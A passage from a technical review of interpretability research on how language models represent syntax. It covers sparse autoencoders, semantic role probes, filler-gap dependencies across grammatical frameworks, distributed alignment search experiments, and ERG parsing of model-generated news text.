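Another difficulty is that some features tend to occur together, as agents and subjects do in most text. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features were nested inside others. None recovered all the true features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned one was typically 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature quality in a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features.

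Zhang and McCoy's task is much easier than that of an SAE trained on ordinary text, which has to find roles among a vast number of other features. Their task has only 159 pairs, with exactly three per sentence, and the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions to represent them.

Scores on real activations can be misleading as well. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well automatic descriptions fitted their features, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. For targeted edits, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. A study of role features should include such a control. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite control, a perfect SAE built from the true features of an artificial dataset. A benchmark is flawed if it doesn't rank this SAE well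 above SAEs with random or shuffled weights.

A successful edit doesn't always show that the model normally uses the feature. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a model with two numbers can illustrate. The first number is 1 if the actor is the agent and −1 if not, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond if it changed. The diagonal direction (1, 1) then predicts the agent perfectly. If a researcher copies the value along this diagonal from a sentence with (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The model's answer changes only because the second number is no longer 0, which never happens in normal use. Conversely, if a model stores a role in two places, removing one may change nothing even though the model normally uses it.

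Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's label weak if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. The best support comes from near misses, such as "Kim seemed to leave" for a supposed agent feature.

### Separating the agent from the subject

In "the actor will see the chef", the actor is the subject, fills the first semantic role of "see" (ARG1 in the ERG), and is the second word. The same is true of the first noun in all 29,645 sentences. A feature that Zhang and McCoy label "subject-actor" might therefore respond to the noun's grammatical function, its semantic role, or its position. In another of their experiments, the model is given a sentence in which a linguist will see a student, and has to complete the passive "the student will be seen by the". But it could answer correctly by naming the person that the second sentence hasn't mentioned.

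Adding other kinds of sentences with the same words would separate the explanations.

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of "see" | ARG1 of "see" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef. | actor | actor | actor |
| The chef will be seen by the actor. | chef | chef | actor |
| The chef that the actor will see has left. | chef | actor | actor |
| The judge persuaded the actor to see the chef. | judge | none expressed | actor |

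A feature for the actor as agent should be active in all four sentences. A feature for the actor as expressed subject should be active only in the first and third sentences. A feature for the actor as first noun should be active only in the first sentence.

The tensor product formula gives an even sharper prediction for the passive. Take the activation for "The actor will see the chef" and subtract the one for "The chef will see the actor". Everything the two sentences share cancels out, which leaves

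$$D_{\text{active}} = W\,\mathrm{vec}\bigl((f_{\text{actor}} - f_{\text{chef}}) \otimes (r_1 - r_2)\bigr).$$

$D_{\text{passive}}$ is the activation for "The chef will be seen by the actor" minus the one for "The actor will be seen by the chef". As in $D_{\text{active}}$, the actor does the seeing in the first sentence and the chef does it in the second. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are ARG1 and ARG2, then $D_{\text{passive}} = D_{\text{active}}$. If they are the first and second noun, then $D_{\text{passive}} = -D_{\text{active}}$. If they are grammatical functions, the two differences should point in roughly opposite directions, but not exactly, because the phrase with "by" isn't an object.

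A model probably stores both kinds of information. Let $R$ be the part of the active difference that comes from roles and $S$ the part that comes from word order. Then $D_{\text{active}} = R + S$ and $D_{\text{passive}} = R - S$, so half their sum gives $R$ and half their difference gives $S$. If the two differences are equally long, the share of the squared length that comes from roles is

$$\frac{1 + \cos(D_{\text{active}}, D_{\text{passive}})}{2}.$$

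A cosine of −0.5 would mean that roles account for a quarter. Denning and colleagues found that reversing the roles changed sentence vectors less than switching to the passive, but their comparison included every effect of the passive form, such as its extra words. Those effects cancel here because each subtraction is between two sentences of the same form.

Control sentences need more than three roles. In the last sentence of the table, the actor is both the one persuaded and the one who sees, so each role has to specify its verb. Leaving out the verbs themselves and the link between them, the ERG's analysis corresponds to

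$$f_{\text{judge}} \otimes r_{\text{persuade},1} + f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{persuade},2} + f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{see},1} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{see},2}.$$

The actor fills two of these roles in every control sentence, so control sentences alone can't separate the roles' contributions. A researcher could learn the vectors from simple sentences, such as "The judge persuaded the actor", and then test whether the sum predicts the activation for the control sentence. With "expected" in place of "persuaded", the grammar predicts that the second term will be missing.

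A linguist could label these few patterns by hand. The ERG becomes useful when the patterns combine, as in "The chef that the judge persuaded the actor to see has left", and the researcher wants thousands of sentences. Someone would still have to confirm the analysis of each pattern, but not again for every choice of nouns.

### Why these results don't carry over to English

In an artificial language, the hidden symbols generate the text. Nobody knows a grammar that generates English this way, and there may not be one, since people choose their words mainly for what they want to say. The ERG's analysis of a sentence is a description that linguists devised afterwards, so it can be wrong in a way that the grammar of an artificial language can't.

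Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a grammar taken from English. They extracted 156 rules from the Penn Treebank, omitting the rare ones, and a network with only 135,000 parameters learned to produce valid strings about 95% of the time. They considered this grammar too easy to reveal much. Its strings consist of parts of speech, not words, so "seemed" and "tried" are the same symbol, a past-tense verb. Learning it therefore did not require the kind of knowledge about roles that a deep grammar contains.

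The hard artificial languages use only three digits, so a network can hardly predict them well without working out the hidden symbols. English words offer other clues, and plausibility alone is often enough to tell who did what. A model might predict most English text well from such clues, so finding hidden symbols in the digit languages doesn't show that a model of English must have learned comparable structure.

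Allen-Zhu and Li didn't probe their networks on grammars that allow several analyses of the same string, because most symbols then have no single correct answer. Ambiguous sentences are common in English, which is another difference from the grammars they probed. In "Kim tried to leave on Monday", for example, Monday can be the day Kim tried or the day Kim meant to leave.

English text also follows more than one set of rules, since it includes dialects, headlines and mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li added errors to part of the training data, their networks learned to switch between two modes. The networks usually continued a correct string correctly, but made more errors when sampling freely after a faulty one. A model of English may likewise have learned several overlapping grammars, while the ERG mainly describes the grammar of edited prose.

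## Whether the structure affects what models do

A probe can find that "guests" is the subject of "donate" even if the model never uses that fact to choose a word. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models make better grammatical choices when probes can recover more accurate syntax trees from their activations.

### Probe scores and grammatical choices

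They tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure behaviour they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should give a higher probability to the good sentence, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", than to the bad one, which ends in "donates". To measure structure, they trained three kinds of linear probe on UD trees: a structural probe, a variant that only rotates and rescales the activations, and a probe that picks each word's head. They ran the probes on the good sentences and fitted a line through 32 points, one for each model:

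$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the model's BLiMP accuracy and $x$ is the share of arcs that the probe got right.

For the structural probe, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so ten more points on the probe went with 1.3 more points on BLiMP. That slope could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12), and the line explained only about 5% of the variation between models. For the probe that picks heads, the slope was zero. BLiMP covers 13 grammatical phenomena, and the probes predicted accuracy on only one of them, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on similarity in word meaning, which has nothing to do with syntax, and it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

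Most of a tree is irrelevant to any one pair, so they also looked at single arcs. For four difficult sets they checked whether the structural probe found the arc that matters, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model got the same pair right. In three of the four sets, the two results agreed in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. This is about what two unrelated results would give. If a probe finds the arc 60% of the time and the model independently gets 60% of the pairs right, they agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

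Timing may be part of the reason. A left-to-right model has to choose between "donate" and "donates" from its activations up to "waiter". The probe needs the vector at "donate", which the model computes only when it predicts the word after "donate", so the arc the probe finds can't have influenced the choice. Models like BERT have a similar problem, because the scoring method hides each word in turn while the probe reads the whole sentence. A UD arc also contains no information about number, so a model could link "guests" to the verb and still lose the information that "guests" is plural.

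The results are also consistent with a weak relationship. The models' overall BLiMP scores lie roughly between 78% and 86%, a narrow range in which to detect a trend with 32 data points. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, so a probe score ten points higher might go with a BLiMP score up to three points higher.

Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations to test the effect, explaining in the preprint that with no correlation there was no causality to investigate. But a model can use the structure even when there is no correlation across models. All 32 models could rely on the link between subject and verb equally and still differ in how easily a linear probe reads it, and those differences would predict nothing about their grammar. Only causal interventions could settle whether a model uses the link.

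Earlier interventions give only a partial answer. Griffiths and Musolesi removed "agent" neurons, which had little effect in larger models. Chen and Chin swapped the activations of verbs but measured distances inside the model rather than the words it predicted. The best evidence about predictions comes from sentences in which a phrase is far from the verb that gives it a role.

### Three accounts of a missing object

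In "What did you put on the table?", "what" refers to the thing put on the table, but it comes at the front of the sentence instead of after "put". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Neither can occur without the other, so "You put on the table" and "What did you put it on the table?" are both ungrammatical. A deep grammar has to connect the filler to the gap to give "what" its role.

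HPSG does this with a single feature called SLASH, which Borsley and Crysmann (2024), in *Unbounded dependencies*, describe in detail. "Put" has three arguments: someone who puts, a thing and a place. If the thing is missing from its usual position, the SLASH feature of "put" contains a description of the missing noun phrase. A head normally takes over whatever is in the SLASH features of its arguments, and a phrase takes over the SLASH feature of its head, so the description moves up the tree:

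```
put                               SLASH {NP}
put on the table                  SLASH {NP}
did you put on the table          SLASH {NP}
What did you put on the table?    SLASH {}
```

The rule that adds "what" requires this filler to match the description of the missing phrase, and then empties the set. Since the description includes an index for what the phrase refers to, "what" is interpreted as the thing that was put. "What does she regret that she put on the table?" works the same way, except that the description passes up through more phrases.

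Relative clauses and many other constructions use the same feature. They differ at the top of the construction, where the description is removed from the set. The relative clause in "the book you put on the table", for instance, has no filler word. HPSG arranges these differences in a hierarchy of phrase types.

LFG connects a filler to its gap with an equation between grammatical functions. The textbook *Lexical-Functional Grammar* lists the possibilities for a fronted phrase, which has the function FOCUS. The phrase may be the object of its own clause, (↑ FOCUS) = (↑ OBJ), of a clause embedded in it, (↑ FOCUS) = (↑ COMP OBJ), or of a clause embedded at any greater depth. Functional uncertainty reduces this endless list to one pattern, (↑ FOCUS) = (↑ COMP* OBJ), where the star allows any number of embedded clauses, including none.

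In TAG, a filler and its gap start in the same elementary tree. Findlay (2023), in *LFG and Tree-Adjoining Grammar*, gives the example "Kassidy Benjamin loves", in which Kassidy is the one Benjamin loves. The elementary tree for "loves" contains the verb, slots for its subject and fronted object, and the gap. To produce "Kassidy Jake thinks Benjamin loves", the tree for "Jake thinks" adjoins between the filler and the gap, separating them without any information about the gap having to pass through "thinks".

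### Distributed alignment search

All three frameworks treat questions, relative clauses and similar constructions as related. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models also treat them as related. They wrote templates for seven constructions. In each, a small change near the beginning determines whether the verb at the end should have an object after it. The table shows six; the seventh uses "I wonder" in place of "I know".

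| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Main question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
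| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction in the activations that controls this expectation. It starts with a pair such as "I know who the man liked", called the source, and "I know that the man liked", called the base. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations at the same word and layer, for instance at "the" in the tenth layer. If $s$ is the source's activation, $b$ the base's, and $a$ a vector of length 1, the method replaces $b$ with

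$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a.$$

Suppose $a$ = (0.6, 0.8), $b$ = (1, 2) and $s$ = (3, 1). Then $b \cdot a$ is 2.2 and $s \cdot a$ is 2.6, so the new activation $b'$ is (1.24, 2.32). It has the source's value of 2.6 along $a$ and is unchanged at right angles to $a$. The model then processes the rest of the base sentence from the altered activation.

Training adjusts only $a$, keeping the model's weights fixed, to make the model predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as if the sentence had contained "who". The researcher can then test the direction on new sentences and on a different construction.

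The score compares the odds of the two continuations before and after the change:

$$\text{ODDS} = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{him})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{.})} + \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{.})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{him})}.$$

If "him" is 20 times as likely as the full stop before the change and one fifth as likely afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 100 and the score is about 4.6.

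### What transferred between constructions

Boguraev and colleagues applied the method to three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained directions on six of the constructions and tested them on the one left out. In the one-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly more strongly to the left-out construction than to two controls, at every word position from the filler onwards.

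The first control was subject–verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The second used sentences without fillers and contrasted verbs like "ran", after which the model should predict a full stop, with verbs like "liked", after which it should predict "him". This control checks whether a direction merely makes full stops more likely. It is a fair test only at the verb, because the paired sentences differ only in irrelevant words before that point. Even at the verb, transfer was weaker than for the real constructions. Relative clauses and pseudo-clefts provide a further check, because the word after their gap is "was" rather than a punctuation mark.

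A direction worked better when the test sentences matched the training sentences in animacy. Even within the same construction, a direction learned from sentences with "who" was less effective in sentences with "what". Directions also tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models see frequent constructions often enough to develop a robust way of processing them, and then reuse it for similar rare ones. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction in the study, but their directions transferred poorly, perhaps because they are the only construction attached to a noun.

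Directions derived from one-clause sentences also worked less consistently in sentences with two clauses. They worked at the first few words, where a left-to-right model has no evidence yet that another clause is coming. Their effect dropped at the first verb, which has to be one like "say" that introduces a clause, and then recovered gradually up to the second verb.

### Models trained on a child's amount of text

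The Pythia models learned from far more text than any person hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. It was trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words of conversation, subtitles from children's television, simplified Wikipedia and similar material. An English-speaking child hears roughly that many words by the age of twelve. Desai and Nair compared 19 stages of training and two constructions, main questions and topicalization, which is very rare in speech to children.

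For directions trained and tested on questions, the score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and 10.6 after 100 million. At 10 million tokens, which corresponds to a child between two and five, the effects were still weak, at around 3. Strong effects, with scores above 8, emerged only after about 50 million. These are the scores at 100 million tokens:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
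|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The directions transferred between the two constructions, but each worked best on its own. Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to help the rare one more than the reverse, but they found the opposite. The difference disappeared with further training, so it may be weak evidence of what the two constructions have in common.

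Desai and Nair conclude that people need some built-in knowledge of language, since children show signs of connecting fillers and gaps at around 18 months. The result shows that this model needed more text than a child, but not which of the many differences between them is responsible. Children also hear intonation and can see what people are talking about, for example. Punctuation is a more serious worry here than in the larger study. A punctuation mark follows the gap in both constructions, and Desai and Nair acknowledge punctuation as a possible confound.

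### Whether sharing supports HPSG

A shared direction is roughly what we would expect if models had something like SLASH. But we would expect the same from LFG's single pattern of equations, or from Minimalism, which handles these dependencies with an operation called Internal Merge (Borsley 2017, *Aspects of the relation between Minimalism and HPSG*). Borsley argues that SLASH gives the better account of the linguistic facts, but the transfer experiments don't bear on that argument. TAG fits a little less directly because "loves" has one tree for questions, another for relative clauses and so on, though a higher-level system called a metagrammar can build these trees from common fragments. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that a model learns each construction separately, but some of the learning may still be separate because transfer was incomplete.

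The frameworks differ in how they treat the words between a filler and its gap. In "What does she regret that she put on the table?", HPSG marks the phrase headed by "regret" as containing a gap, while TAG's tree for "regret" doesn't indicate one. But a left-to-right model has to retain information about "what" until it reaches "put", whichever theory is right, so finding that information at "regret" would not be evidence for HPSG over TAG.

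The direction is also much simpler than SLASH. It holds one number, which can indicate that a gap is coming but can hardly identify what fills it. SLASH contains a whole description of the missing phrase, and the roles depend on that description. To test whether a model carries similar information, a researcher could take "I know which actor the chef saw", insert activations from the same sentence with "judge" in place of "actor", and then ask the model whom the chef saw. The inserted activations would need to cover more than one dimension. If the answer changed from the actor to the judge, the model would be carrying the filler's identity to the gap, as all the deep grammars require. It would be unsurprising if animacy affected such a mechanism, because "who" and "what" would have different descriptions.

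HPSG's hierarchy of phrase types can predict which pairs of constructions should show the most transfer, whereas a general theory with one mechanism would predict only that transfer occurs. Boguraev and colleagues found stronger transfer between constructions that resembled each other in the kind of filler, in whether an auxiliary like "did" comes before the subject, and in the kind of word that introduces the construction. These are mostly properties of the top of the dependency, which is where HPSG puts the differences between constructions. A researcher could count how many types two constructions share in the ERG and test whether that number predicts how well a direction transfers, after controlling for frequency. So far, the experiments have used hand-written templates and not the ERG's own analyses.

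### Running the grammar over what models write

The ERG's output has played a larger role in studies of model-generated text. Researchers parse the text with the ERG, count how often each rule and word class occurs, and compare the counts with those for human writing.

In an early study, *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG*, Wei, Pham and colleagues (2018) trained an older kind of translation network on about 1.4 million pairs of French and English sentences. The ERG could parse all the English sentences in these pairs. It could also parse 93.2% of 200,000 new translations. In nearly half of the failures, the parser ran out of time or memory. In most of the rest, it tried every possibility and found no analysis. Two linguistics students, one of them an author, checked 100 short sentences from this last group. They judged 60 ungrammatical and 35 grammatical,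 and set 5 aside. Whether the ERG rejected a sentence was therefore a poor guide to whether that sentence was bad.

Wei and colleagues also found that the network matched human translators well in its use of common rules and less well for rare ones. But some differences came from the French source text. The human translation of "quel paradoxe !" was "what a paradox this is !", while the network translated it more literally as "what a paradox !", which the ERG counts as a fragment.

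Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the method to six language models from 2023: four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral. Each model received a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article, and wrote an opening paragraph. The real articles had appeared after the models' release, so the models couldn't have memorised them. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy,

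$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all constructions that belong to type $i$. Human text scored 3.34 and the models between 3.22 and 3.28. Since $e^H$ gives the number of equally common types that would be just as varied, this corresponds to about 28 constructions for people and 25 to 27 for models. With the ERG's word classes the order reversed, and every model except Falcon was more varied than the journalists.

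They also compared the profiles of 12 individual journalists by the cosine similarity of their counts. The journalists differed more from each other than from the models. This fits the suggestion that a model writes like an average author, because an average is usually closer to each member of a group than the members are to one another.

The counts for single constructions need to be interpreted with some care. The table shows a few of them for samples of 25,000 sentences. The last column was added for this report.

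| Construction | People | Models, average | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject with its predicate | 17,850 | 27,753 | 1.55 |
| Relative clause | 4,929 | 6,721 | 1.36 |
| Clause with an extracted subject | 5,072 | 7,327 | 1.44 |
| Fronted wh-phrase outside a question ("How best to proceed") | 149 | 306 | 2.05 |
| Participial clause ("having tried that") | 1,736 | 1,116 | 0.64 |

Zamaraeva and colleagues report that models tend to use more relative clauses than journalists. This is true per sentence, but ordinary combinations of subject and predicate are also more common in the models' sentences. For every 100 of these combinations, the models wrote about 24 relative clauses and the journalists about 28. Fronted wh-phrases are more common in the models' text by either measure. None of the differences in individual constructions remained significant after the researchers corrected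 for the number of comparisons.

### A second generation of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, and with *New York Times* articles from 2025. Unlike the 2023 models, the newer models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Text | Sentences with an analysis | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of up to 15 tokens |
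|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 93.4% | 22.3 | 33% |
| Models, 2023 | 96.4–97.7% | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 94.8% | 22.2 | 32% |
| Models, 2025 | 97.9–98.5% | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The journalists' variety hardly changed between the two periods. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones, and a much narrower range of word classes. They wrote longer sentences, yet the ERG could analyse more of them. Most of the models' advantage over the journalists in 2025 comes from sentences that exceeded the parser's limits, which were 2.6% of the journalists' sentences and under 1% of any model's. Excluding these, the grammar failed on about 2.6% of the journalists' sentences and 1.1 to 1.3% of the models'. Sentence length doesn't explain the difference in parsing time, since sentences of 46 to 50 tokens took 54 seconds on average for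 GPT-4o and 84 for the *New York Times*.

The study suggests that training to follow instructions narrowed the models' style. That is plausible, but the two generations also differ in size, training data and prompting. The researchers had the older models continue a text, but told the newer ones to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions alone might discourage fragments and very short sentences. GPT-4o also produced very few quotations, and the researchers suspect that its developers had trained it to avoid making things up, in which case training meant to improve accuracy also changed its syntax.

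### From counts to experiments inside a model

None of these counts shows how a model produces a construction. Two models that assign the same probability to every sentence would have identical counts, even if one kept track of fillers and gaps and the other had memorised a huge number of phrases. The analyses come from the ERG, which would assign them to the same words whoever wrote them. The lower variety in the newer models' writing also doesn't mean that they can't process the constructions they rarely produce. A model that rarely writes quotations may still understand them well.

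The counts are more useful for choosing which constructions to test. A construction that models use much more or less often per clause than people do is a good candidate for an intervention. The fronted wh-phrases outside questions are one such candidate, because they contain a filler and a gap, and Boguraev and colleagues' method would need only a new template to include them.

A sharper test could use the word classes. In the samples that Zamaraeva and colleagues compared, only the journalists used "law" with a clause stating its content, as in "a law that shops must close on Sundays". The ERG lists this noun separately from the ordinary noun "law", which both people and models used and which can take a relative clause, as in "a law that parliament passed". Both examples begin with "a law that", but only the relative clause contains a gap.

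The same ambiguity allows an experiment to hold the words constant. "The claim that the critic liked" could continue with "her", in which case the claim is that the critic liked someone, or with "was", in which case the critic liked the claim. A researcher could reduce the value of the activation at "liked" along the direction learned from other relative clauses. If the model uses that direction to represent a gap, "her" should become more likely and "was" less likely. Repeating the test with "law" in place of "claim" would show whether models predict a gap more strongly after a noun they rarely use with a content clause.
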